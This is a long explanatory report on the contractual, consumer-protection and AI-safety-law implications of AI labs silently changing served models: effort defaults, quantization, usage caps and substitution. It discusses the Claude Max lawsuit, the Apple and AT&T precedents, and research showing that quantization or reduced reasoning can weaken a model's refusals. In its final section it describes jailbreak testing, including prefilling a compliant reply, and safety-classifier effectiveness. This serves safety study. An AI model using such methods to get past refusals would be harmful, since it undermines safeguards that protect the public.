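Businesses get somewhat more from OpenAI. The table compares the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's long-standing Cloud agreement.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to change the service | May update it | No general clause | May make commercially reasonable updates |
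| Notice if the service gets worse | Email if an update materially reduces functionality | None promised | Notice of material changes to customers who sign up for it |
| Refunds | None, with narrow exceptions | No general right | Credits for missed uptime |
| Promise of quality | Service will match its documentation in all material respects | None ("as is") | Mainly service-level agreements |
| Most the customer can recover | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
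| Disputes | Individual arbitration | Individual arbitration | Courts |

After OpenAI gives notice that an update has materially reduced functionality, the customer has five business days to decide to leave, and must then give 30 days' written notice. According to ConductAtlas, the version of the contract dated 1 January 2026 still includes this right. OpenAI could argue that the right doesn't apply when a model reasons less but still has all its functions. A customer who never receives a notice also can't use the right, although OpenAI's failure to send one could itself be a breach.

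Leaving may be expensive too. A customer that ends the agreement early must immediately pay the rest of its minimum commitment, unless it terminated "for cause". The agreement does not make clear whether a reduction in functionality counts as cause. A company that had committed to spend $5 million and had spent $2 million could therefore owe the other $3 million if it left because the service got worse.

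Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer's access if serving that customer "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". Anthropic can therefore ration its service openly when costs rise, but the clause doesn't mention serving something cheaper under the same name.

### Why a worse answer rarely breaches a service-level agreement

In a service-level agreement, the provider promises a measurable level of performance and usually gives the customer a credit on a later bill if it misses that level. The usual measure is uptime, the share of time or requests for which the servers respond without an error. In 2025 OpenAI promised 99.9% uptime to API customers who reserved capacity, which allows 43 minutes of failure over 30 days. Anthropic set a target of 99.5% for a similar service, which allows 3.6 hours over the same period.

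Uptime normally measures whether a server responds, regardless of how good its answers are. If Anthropic had counted the whole 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1's quality in August 2025 as an outage, uptime for the month would have been 92.4%, whereas a normal uptime measure would have recorded no failure.

Some agreements also promise a minimum speed. This can make the problem worse, because a lab struggling to meet the promise could switch to a quantized or smaller model to avoid owing customers a credit.

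### Is a snapshot a contractual promise?

Anthropic promises in its technical documentation to keep the weights behind a model identifier fixed, but the promise doesn't cover the serving infrastructure. Its commercial terms include documentation among the services it supplies "as is". A customer who discovered different weights behind the same identifier would have a strong complaint, but the terms contain no express warranty to rely on.

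OpenAI's warranty may give its snapshots firmer legal backing, because its definition of "documentation" includes what OpenAI publishes for everyone. OpenAI has described snapshots on its model pages as a way to lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". A customer could argue that this covers numerical precision and routing as well as the weights, since all of them affect behaviour. OpenAI could reply that small differences are not material and that it never guaranteed accurate answers. That reply would be less convincing if the model's scores on the customer's own tests fell by several points.

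API customers can reduce the uncertainty by setting the reasoning effort in every request. Changes to the default then do not affect them, and a lab that ignored the setting would not be delivering what its documentation describes.

Retirement notices only give developers time to switch. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but that promise does not cover how well the model will work in the meantime.

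### How far US law limits the right to modify

Contracts under California law include an implied duty of good faith, which forbids either side from depriving the other of the contract's benefits. The duty matters most when a contract gives one side discretion, but it is weak against an express clause. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), a lease allowed the landlord to end it if the tenant asked to sublet. The landlord did so in order to collect the higher rent that would otherwise have gone to the tenant. The California Supreme Court found no breach, because the duty of good faith could not forbid what the lease expressly allowed.

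The rule against illusory promises limits how much discretion a contract can give a company. If a company may do whatever it likes, including nothing, it has not really promised anything, and its "promise" cannot support a contract. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a record company had the right to market Tom Waits's recordings or not. A California appeals court explained that it would use the duty of good faith to override such a clause only if the contract would otherwise be illusory. This contract was not illusory, because the company had also guaranteed payments.

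Read literally, Anthropic's clause would let it take a subscriber's $200 and deliver nothing. A court would probably reject that reading and require a real service for the month. But Claude at medium effort is a real service, so that requirement would not stop Anthropic from lowering the default effort. Proving that Anthropic's promise is illusory might not help the customer much either, because the court would then have no promise to enforce. Customers have had more success using the rule against illusory promises to escape a clause. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause because Blockbuster could change its terms whenever it wanted.

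A good-faith claim is stronger against OpenAI's consumer terms, because they don't expressly permit every kind of change. A subscriber could argue that a right to update a service while "improving" it does not include secretly making it worse to save money. To win, the subscriber would probably need internal messages showing that this was OpenAI's purpose.

A business could also recover more if the lab made the cut deliberately. OpenAI's business agreement lifts its limits on liability for "gross negligence or willful misconduct", which might let a customer claim lost profits. Anthropic's terms have no such exception. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that contracts cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but can limit them for a simple breach of contract. An Anthropic customer would therefore need to prove something more than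 a breach, such as fraud, to escape the limits.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law gives consumers much stronger protection against unannounced changes. Under Article 19 of Directive (EU) 2019/770, a trader that supplies a digital service over time may change it beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The trader must also explain the change clearly and make it at no extra cost to the consumer.

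If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the trader must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later.

A lab short of chips might still have a valid reason, since the directive's introductory notes give adapting a service to "an increased number of users" as a possible example. The consumer also has no right under Article 19 to leave if the trader lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost. An effort selector might satisfy this, as long as the higher setting is as good as the service was before and uses up the subscriber's allowance no faster.

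The directive also requires the quality and performance consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the trader's public statements. Anthropic's pledge could therefore count in Europe even though it is outside the contract. If a defect appears during a subscription, the trader has to prove the service met the standard. This helps consumers a lot, because the lab has the records and an individual can't run thousands of test tasks.

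The labs have only partly adapted their European terms to these rules. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* promise 30 days' notice of any change that materially harms the customer, while the US version covers only changes to the terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland promise 30 days' notice "where feasible" if a change would materially reduce functionality, and a partial refund for customers who leave. Both companies are vaguer about their reasons for making changes. OpenAI's examples include changes in "the usual course of developing our Services", and Anthropic says its services are "novel and will change". Neither company mentions saving money, and a court might find both explanations too general to count as a valid reason.

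Section 40 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets a trader modify digital content if the contract allows it, but the modified version must still be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. The section does not require the trader to have a reason or give notice. Another part of the Act lists terms that a court may find unfair, including terms that let a trader alter a product's characteristics without a valid reason.

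UK lawyers could argue about whether a chatbot subscription is digital content or a service, and different rules apply to each. The question matters less for Anthropic's customers, because the company accepts in its UK *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that paying subscribers have rights to satisfactory quality, fitness for purpose and a service that matches its description.

### One subscriber in three places

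Imagine that Anthropic lowers the default reasoning effort for a $200-a-month subscriber without telling anyone. The subscriber could restore the old setting but does not know that it has changed. (When Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code in 2026, it did tell users.)

| | California | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic have to tell the subscriber? | No | Yes, and in advance if the harm is more than minor | Only under its own terms, if the reduction is material and notice is feasible |
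| Best argument | Breach of good faith | Unlawful change, or quality below the legal standard | Quality no longer satisfactory or as described |
| Who has to prove the quality? | Subscriber | Mostly Anthropic | Mostly the subscriber |
| Likely remedy | Probably none under the contract | Old setting restored, a price reduction, or an exit with a partial refund | Old setting restored or a price reduction, plus a partial refund on leaving |

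The German subscriber has the strongest position. Germany put Article 19 into section 327r of its Civil Code, and Anthropic's terms let European consumers sue in their local courts under local law. Anthropic's best defence would be that the harm was minor, since its own tests found Claude only slightly less intelligent at medium effort. That defence might succeed against someone who mostly asks simple questions, but it would be weaker against someone who uses Claude for difficult programming. Even a minor change required a clear explanation, which Anthropic didn't give in this example.

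In the UK, much depends on what Anthropic told the subscriber before the sale. If it advertised high effort as part of the plan, the service no longer matches its description. If it promised only access to a named model, the subscriber would have to show that the answers had become unsatisfactory for a $200 product.

Many people who pay $200 a month for a programming tool use it for work and could lose most of this protection, because the German and British rules cover people acting mainly outside their trade or profession. Anthropic's consumer terms in both countries also forbid commercial use, so a freelance programmer in Berlin may have little more protection than one in San Francisco.

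### What a large customer could negotiate

A large customer can ask for promises that the standard terms leave out, as the US government has done. The version of OpenAI's agreement approved for federal buyers in April 2026 adds a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the customer has contracted for. It also drops arbitration and the sentence that makes an unpaid minimum commitment due at once. Under an earlier federal agreement, material changes to OpenAI's policies applied only if the customer agreed. But the 2026 version still contains no promise about reasoning effort, precision or test scores.

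A clause that covered quality might read:

> The provider will give 30 days' written notice before changing the weights, numerical precision, default reasoning effort, context handling or routing of the named model. Each month the customer may run the agreed set of 3,000 tasks. If the success rate is more than two points below the baseline in two consecutive months, the customer may either require the provider to restore the earlier configuration and credit 20% of fees from the first failed test, or end the contract without owing the rest of its minimum commitment.

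The size of the test affects how well it can distinguish a real decline from chance. If a model normally solves 80% of the tasks, chance alone would produce a drop of more than two points in about one run in 40. Over a year of monthly runs, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach one in four, so the clause requires two failures in a row. A real decline of three points would exceed the two-point limit in about five runs out of six. If each task cost as much as the earlier contract question, a monthly run would cost about $675, although long programming tasks would cost far more.

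The customer should keep the test tasks private and mix them with ordinary requests, so that the lab can't give them special treatment. The lab will probably want an exception for urgent security fixes. It may also refuse to give notice of every change in precision, since some are harmless. In that case, the customer could give up the list of settings and keep the test, which would catch a harmful change whatever its cause.

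The best place for the clause is the signed order form. Under OpenAI's agreement, the order form takes priority over the standard terms, and later changes to those terms generally do not apply to order forms both sides have already signed.

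## When does a silent change break consumer protection law?

A lab can break consumer protection law even if its contract allows it to make the service worse. These laws prohibit companies from misleading people into paying and from treating them unfairly. A silent change can therefore be unlawful if it makes an earlier advertisement false, or if it would put buyers off and the lab keeps selling subscriptions without mentioning it.

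### Deception and unfairness under federal law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in 1983. A company deceives consumers if something it says or leaves out is likely to mislead people acting reasonably, and the point is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

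Complete silence is harder to challenge legally than a half-truth. *International Harvester* (1984) concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel when a driver opened the tank. The FTC decided that the manufacturer had not deceived buyers by failing to mention such a rare danger, but that its failure to warn them was unfair.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses can be substantial if enough people suffer them. The pest-control company Orkin sold contracts that customers could renew for life at a fixed annual fee, then raised the fee on more than 200,000 of these contracts and collected over $7 million extra. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this was unfair, although the FTC had not accused Orkin of deception.

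Like Orkin, a lab that secretly lowers reasoning effort takes a little from each of many people, who can't avoid a loss they don't know about. But Orkin broke its contracts, while many labs' terms allow them to change the service. The lab could also argue that users benefit from faster responses.

The FTC can sue under Section 5, but customers cannot. *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) took away the FTC's usual way of getting refunds directly from a federal court, so it now usually has to go through a slower administrative process first or show that the company broke a more specific rule.

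### California's three statutes

Customers instead rely mainly on state law. Anthropic's and OpenAI's headquarters are both in California, which has three overlapping statutes.

| Statute | What it prohibits | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Refunds and court orders |
| False Advertising Law (FAL) | Advertising that the company knew or should have known was misleading | Refunds and court orders |
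| Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) | Listed practices, such as claiming benefits or quantities that a service does not have | Damages, court orders and legal fees |

The CLRA is the most valuable to consumers because it allows damages, but it covers only people who buy for personal, family or household use.

California law also treats silence more leniently than false statements. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that Mars did not have to disclose on its chocolate wrappers that its cocoa supply might involve child labour. The court distinguished this from a defect that affects a product's central function. Reasoning is central to what a language model does, so a large undisclosed drop in reasoning ability would be easier to challenge than Mars's silence was, though a small drop might not count as a defect.

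### Why a number is riskier than praise

Courts call vague praise "puffery" and assume that reasonable people do not rely on it. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), the Ninth Circuit treated the grass-seed slogan "Less is More" as puffery but let a legal claim over "50% Less Mowing" proceed, because buyers could measure the reduction. An AI lab's promise of "20 times more usage" is measurable in the same way, while "our most intelligent model" is closer to puffery.

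The FTC makes a similar distinction. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text.

Anthropic's pledge never to intentionally degrade its models because of demand is a specific claim about the company's conduct that internal records could prove false, even though it contains no number. The word "intentionally" protects Anthropic if a bug caused the degradation.

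### The Claude Max case

The most advanced case over what AI subscribers receive is about quantity. On 14 June 2026 Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C. (not the journalist of the same surname), sued Anthropic in a proposed class action, which means he wants the court's permission to represent a group of customers. *Anthropic Claude Max Usage Class Action Lawsuit 2026* (Levine, 2026) describes the group as everyone in the United States who has bought a Claude Max plan on Anthropic's website or desktop app since 9 April 2025.

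Anthropic advertised its $100 and $200 Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro. Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) compares those multiples with the figures in emails Anthropic sent in July 2025 to announce weekly limits. Each subscriber received figures only for their own plan, so the mismatch was visible only to someone who compared emails from different plans.

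| Plan | Monthly price | Advertised usage | Expected weekly hours of Sonnet 4 | Actual multiple of Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pro | $17–20 | — | 40–80 | 1 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 times Pro | 140–280 | 3.5 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 times Pro | 240–480 | 6 |

According to the complaint, the $200 plan provided six to eight times as much usage of the larger Opus 4 model as Pro. Anthropic gave Pro users no figure for Opus, so this estimate assumes that Max 5x provided five times as much as Pro. If the ratio was 3.5, as it was for Sonnet, the $200 plan provided only about four to six times as much.

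Kahn also objects to a "Save 50%" label on the $200 plan. The label would be accurate if the plan provided four times the usage of the $100 plan. On the Sonnet figures, it provided 1.7 times as much, so each hour cost about 17% more than on the $100 plan.

Anthropic answers that the multiples apply to each five-hour session. Kahn says one fully used session could take 15% of the week's allowance on the $200 plan, so fewer than seven full sessions would exhaust it. If that plan still gave six times Pro's weekly usage, a Pro subscriber could fill about 22 sessions a week, though each would be much smaller. The promise about sessions and the complaint about weekly usage can therefore both be accurate.

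Timing also matters for silent changes. Anthropic began selling Max in April 2025, several months before it introduced weekly limits. Without those limits, 20 times more usage in every session could also mean up to 20 times more in a month. The advertisement became much harder to defend after Anthropic added the limits and kept the slogan. Anthropic had told existing subscribers about the limits, but that did not help someone who signed up later and saw only the sales page.

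Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the subscribers were ignoring what it had promised, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. The company pointed to a notice on its sales page that usage limits applied and to a help page that explained the sessions.

According to Justia's *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, the test is whether "a significant portion" of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. In his ruling of 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse reasoned that because customers pay monthly, they could plausibly expect five or 20 times more usage each month. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the explanation of sessions was two links away from the main sales pages.

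The case can continue on claims of negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, and on a CLRA claim by a second subscriber, Solomon Smith. Tse dismissed Kahn's CLRA claim because Kahn had not given enough detail to show personal rather than commercial use. He also dismissed the UCL and FAL claims. Under *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), federal courts often dismiss such claims when plaintiffs could get damages another way, so the dismissal does not necessarily mean that the advertising was lawful.

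Constantin reports that Tse rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits in the middle of billing periods. This part of the ruling attracted less attention, but it is probably the most reassuring for a lab thinking about changing its service. In this case, Anthropic faced more legal risk from what its advertisement promised than from cutting usage after people had paid.

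A filing of 8 September was probably an expanded version of the same case, though Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* (2026) describes it as a new class action. Monica Vaca, one of the lawyers behind the filing, also represented Kahn in June, and Tse's ruling refers to a single consolidated complaint by Kahn and Smith. Vaca argued that subscribers "don't know what's in the black box".

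No court has decided whether Anthropic misled anyone; at this stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had until 2 December to amend the dismissed claims and that, if they did not, Anthropic must respond to the existing complaint by 16 December. Anthropic's consumer terms send disputes to courts in San Francisco, so arbitration is not an obstacle.

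In November, Anthropic replaced Max 20x with a $200 plan called Ultra, which it advertises as giving ten times Pro's weekly usage. It now promises subscribers to the $100 plan five times Pro's usage, both per session and per week. These promises are easier to check and, if Anthropic keeps them, much easier to defend.

### A suit about worse answers

In another proposed class action, Isabelo Pascual accuses Anthropic of charging full price while Claude Code was working badly in March and April 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026). The complaint covers weaker reasoning, lost context and repeated tasks, and also a change on 26 March that made subscribers use up their five-hour limits faster during weekday peak hours. It is unclear how far the case has progressed.

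Pascual has an unusual advantage, because Anthropic has already published dates and causes for much of the decline. But a fault does not by itself show that Anthropic made a false statement, and Anthropic had told users inside the product about the lower default effort. The case for deception would be stronger if Anthropic's records showed that it knew about a serious fault and kept selling subscriptions without mentioning it. Every monthly renewal after it learned of the fault would then arguably be a purchase by someone who lacked a material fact.

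The nearest case involving OpenAI is a suit in which ChatGPT users accuse Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The suit concerns the supply of computing, not a change to a model. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed its antitrust claim. Subscribers who sued OpenAI itself over worse answers would first have to deal with the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms.

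### Apple's slower iPhones

The closest precedent for a hidden reduction in performance is Apple's slowing of older iPhones. Some of these phones were shutting down without warning because their worn batteries could not supply enough power during heavy use. In January 2017 Apple released iOS 10.2.1, which prevented many of these shutdowns by limiting the peak speed of affected phones. Apple said publicly that the update reduced shutdowns, but not that it could slow the phone.

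Outsiders found out in December 2017. A Reddit user reported that an iPhone 6s had become much faster after a battery replacement. John Poole, whose company makes the speed test Geekbench, then compared scores from many phones. Before the update, most iPhone 6s scores clustered around one value. Afterwards, more clusters appeared at lower speeds, which suggested deliberate limits rather than gradual ageing.

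Apple admitted the practice within days. It apologized, cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29, and later let users turn the limits off. Many customers suspected that Apple had imposed the limits to make them buy new phones, which Apple denied.

In 2020 Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle a US class action, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement offered about $25 per phone, but so few owners filed claims that they received about $92 each when payments began in January 2024. A separate settlement with more than 30 states required Apple to pay $113 million and to be open about how it managed battery performance.

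A lab that secretly lowers reasoning effort closely resembles Apple. Both change a product after sale for a defensible technical reason, without telling customers why it has got worse. Apple still paid, because its customers' main complaint was that they had not known. Someone who knew the cause could have bought a new battery instead of a new phone, just as a Claude user who knows about a lower default can raise it again.

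But iPhone owners could test their phones before and after replacing the battery, and Apple could not use its servers to change the results. They also owned the phones, so they could argue that Apple had damaged their property, whereas a subscriber has only temporary access to a model and can cancel the next month. Because Apple settled, no court decided whether Apple's silence was itself unlawful.

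### AT&T's "unlimited" data

The FTC's case against AT&T is a closer parallel to changes made because capacity is short. AT&T had sold iPhone users "unlimited" data plans and let them keep those plans after it stopped offering them to new customers in 2010. In 2011 it began throttling subscribers who passed a monthly threshold, in some cases as low as two gigabytes. Their data still worked, but often at speeds 80% to 90% lower, too slow for video or even ordinary web browsing.

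The FTC sued AT&T in October 2014, alleging that the company had throttled at least 3.5 million customers and that this was both unfair and deceptive. AT&T replied that it had informed everyone through notices on its bills and a national press release, and that the FTC had no authority over a telephone company. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 2016 that the FTC lacked authority, but a larger group of the court's judges reversed that decision in 2018.

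AT&T settled in November 2019, eight years after the throttling began. It paid $60 million, or about $17 for each of the 3.5 million customers. The settlement also barred it from advertising the speed or amount of its data, including by calling it "unlimited", unless it disclosed any material restrictions prominently, rather than in fine print or behind a hyperlink.

The Claude Max case closely resembles the AT&T case. In both, customers say the advertised quantity hid a limit that the company had disclosed less visibly. A lab that sold "unlimited" use of a model and then secretly gave heavy users worse answers would be in a similar position to AT&T.

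The comparison with AT&T is weaker for an ordinary cut to reasoning effort. Labs rarely promise subscribers a set amount of reasoning, and a model that solves 77% of tasks instead of 80% is much less obviously impaired than a phone that can't load a web page. Many AT&T customers also had long contracts with fees for leaving early, which made the harm harder to avoid. Most chatbot subscribers can leave within a month, but they will do so only if they notice the cut.

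### What the FTC has been doing about AI

Most of the FTC's AI cases concern exaggerated claims about what a product can do. In September 2024 it announced several under the name Operation AI Comply, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The agency has kept pursuing false performance claims since the change of administration in 2025, as in the Workado case.

The FTC has become more cautious about broader legal theories. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write detailed customer reviews from few details, concluding that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The White House had earlier issued a plan directing the agency to review past AI cases. Given these priorities, the FTC seems more likely to act against a lab that names one model and serves another than against one that changes an engineering setting it never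 advertised.

### Misleading omissions in the EU and UK

European law treats silence more strictly. Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bars traders from omitting material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. The rule also covers decisions after the sale to keep a product or exercise a contractual right, so it can protect a subscriber who would have cancelled if the lab had disclosed a change.

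In 2020 France applied these rules to Apple, announcing a €25 million fine because the company had not told iPhone owners that updates could slow their phones. The French authorities treated this as a misleading omission. Italy had already fined Apple €10 million in 2018, partly over the same updates.

A more specific EU rule has applied since 27 September 2026. A trader that withholds the fact that a software update will harm the use of a digital service commits an unfair practice in all circumstances, so regulators do not have to show that the omission would have changed anyone's decision. Changing a default on a lab's own servers may not count as a "software update", because lawmakers were thinking mainly of updates that users install. A new version of an app that lowers the default effort fits that term much more easily.

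In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 similarly bans misleading omissions. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. For Anthropic, the maximum would be above $3 billion based on revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone, though actual fines are usually far lower. Consumers have a right to redress for misleading statements but generally not for omissions, so a case against a company that said nothing about a change would depend mostly on the regulator.

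### Four changes a lab might make

The table gives the likely position of a lab that makes each change to a consumer subscription.

| Change | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Lossless speed-up, not announced | Lawful | Lawful |
| Lower usage cap, announced | Usually lawful, unless advertising still promises more | Usually lawful, with a possible right to leave |
| Lower default effort, not announced | Uncertain | Probably unlawful if it noticeably harms the service |
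| Cheaper model under the old name, secret | Probably deceptive | Probably unlawful |

A lossless speed-up gives customers the same answers sooner, so knowing about it would not change what most of them decide. A lab could still get into legal trouble if it promised never to change its serving software and then did.

Announcing a cap lets subscribers decide whether to stay, but only if they see the announcement. AT&T's notices on customers' bills did not satisfy the FTC. A lab must also correct its sales pages, or new customers will rely on promises it no longer keeps. People who have paid for a year in advance have a stronger complaint than monthly subscribers, because they cannot avoid the loss by cancelling.

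Whether a lab can legally lower the default effort setting without announcing it depends most on what the lab has said. Suppose it advertises GPT-5.6 Luna's score on command-line tasks at maximum effort but sets subscribers' default to medium, which lowers that score by about 28 points. A reasonable buyer could feel misled unless the lab clearly states which setting produced the score. A footnote would help the lab, although the rulings and settlements on hidden disclosures suggest that the footnote's placement matters. If the lab has published no such score and the decline is about one point, US law may give the subscriber no remedy.

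Secret substitution is the easiest of the four to call deceptive, because the lab falsely states which model the customer is using, and the FTC presumes that express claims like this are material. API customers' losses can also be easy to calculate. At OpenAI's prices, a customer who paid for Sol and received Luna would have overpaid by 80% of the bill, even if many of the answers were just as good. A secretly quantized copy of the right model is harder to classify, since customers may disagree about whether it is still the model they bought.

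### What a plaintiff would struggle to prove

Kahn could work out the gap in usage from Anthropic's own emails. Someone who suspects that a model has become worse usually has only some bad answers, and would need thousands of test tasks to show a decline of a few points. The lab's records could show whether the model got worse, but plaintiffs normally cannot demand them until their case survives a motion to dismiss. Federal courts also require plaintiffs who allege fraud to specify details such as what was false and when, and those details may exist only in the lab's records.

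Harm is difficult to measure even when the change is certain. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that buyers have lost money if they paid more than they would have without a misleading label. But it is hard to estimate how much less a subscriber would pay for a model that fails three more tasks in every hundred. The loss also varies among subscribers. A programmer may have wasted days on bad code while someone who asks for recipes lost nothing. The lab would use such differences to argue that the court should not let subscribers sue as a group.

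Reliance is another problem for plaintiffs. Kahn saw the "20x" claim on the page where he upgraded, but few subscribers will have read a pledge on Anthropic's status page before paying. Under the UCL, *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) requires only the named plaintiffs to prove reliance on a false statement, so the lawyers may need to find just one person who read the pledge. In a case about silence, a named plaintiff has to show that they would have noticed a disclosure and acted differently. The lab could reply that plenty of people kept subscribing after complaints about quality became widespread.

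Many of the people most affected will also have used the model for work, which can exclude them from the CLRA and most European consumer protection. Kahn says he wanted Claude Code for programming and used it for personal purposes, but the judge wanted more detail.

A lab's own postmortem can make a plaintiff's case much easier to prove, since plaintiffs may learn from it what changed, when, and whom it affected. US evidence rules generally prevent them from using a later repair to prove that the lab was at fault, but the rules give less protection to a published account of what went wrong. A lab that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish less, even though openness would help it regain customers' trust.

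## Do AI safety laws require a lab to report changes to a served model?

A silent change can also affect people who never bought the product. Before release, a lab tests whether its model refuses to help with weapons or cyberattacks, whether it tells the truth, and whether people could lose control of it. The lab runs these tests on particular serving configurations. If it later stores the weights in fewer bits, shortens the reasoning or screens fewer requests for misuse, the public gets a configuration that may never have been tested. AI safety laws make labs publish some of their safety findings, but in the United States, whether those laws apply to such a change depends on the phrase "substantially modified", which they don't define.

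### Quantization and refusals

A quantized model can lose some of its safety training and still answer ordinary questions as well as before. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six small open-weight models. In ten versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers roughly held up or improved. The worst of the ten was a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B.

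Seven of the ten came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, and the other three stored weights in two or three bits. Refusal rates changed by less than three points in versions with five to eight bits and in those made with a third 4-bit method, so the method mattered here too. Kadadekar also tested truthfulness and resistance to bias. No quality measure moved in the same direction as any safety measure across all six models, so a lab can't use one as a stand-in for the other.

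Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small models 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of them at 16 bits and 35% at 4 bits, though it also became more likely to refuse harmless requests written in the same style. In another test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, and Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 18% of the time at 16 bits and 24% at 4 bits. The third model showed no significant change on either test.

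To find out why, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors, and on average these changed almost nothing. Reversing the direction of the real rounding errors reversed the effect. The effect therefore depends on which way each weight is rounded, which nobody can tell from the number of bits. This may help explain why Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same Llama model had refusal rates 21 to 23 points lower on harmful requests, although the two studies also used different prompts. At 8 bits, Kaya found no net change in any of the three models, even though the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts.

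Other results are just as mixed. Kaya cites a 2025 audit of 66 quantized versions, which found that no method was consistently the safest. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% when it was quantized to 4 bits, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose slightly. Refusal rates varied much more between models, from 10% to 75% before quantization.

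All these models are far smaller than a leading lab's flagship. The best evidence on a large model comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits, and every version complied with about 82% of harmless requests. In one speed test, the 4-bit version produced six times as many tokens per chip as the original. To make the 4-bit version, Reflection AI compared several methods and kept parts of the model at 16 bits. Careful quantization can apparently make a large model much cheaper to run without weakening its refusals, but a lab still has to test each version to confirm this.

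### Refusals with less reasoning

The evidence on reasoning effort is more limited. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests that scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long text, so the model had to work out what the request was for. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b responded safely more often at higher effort, though each increase in effort helped less than the last. At low effort, it did worst when connecting the pieces took several steps.

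*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), by contrast, reports that reasoning does not consistently improve a model's decision to refuse. The decision was largely predictable from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The conflicting findings could both be right, since a model may recognize a plainly harmful request at once but need to reason to spot a disguised one. In that case, cutting reasoning would be riskiest for agents, which read long files and web pages that someone else may have written.

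Effort can affect other choices too. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measured how often models put protecting one subject ahead of weighing the consequences, using the same 285 prompts at each available effort level. Several models did this less at higher effort, but there was no uniform pattern.

Less reasoning can also make a model less dangerous. At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 28 points lower on command-line tasks, so it would probably be worse at hacking. A lab that tests for dangerous abilities at maximum effort and then serves the model at medium is being cautious. But the lab can learn how reliably the model refuses only by testing the configuration the public gets.

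### Safety classifiers use computing too

Besides relying on the model to refuse, labs run classifiers, smaller programs that screen conversations for misuse. These take computing that could serve customers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's 2025 system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to computing costs. The version Anthropic described in 2026 adds about 1%. On Anthropic's first-half serving bill of $2.4 billion, the old overhead would come to about $570 million and the new one to about $24 million.

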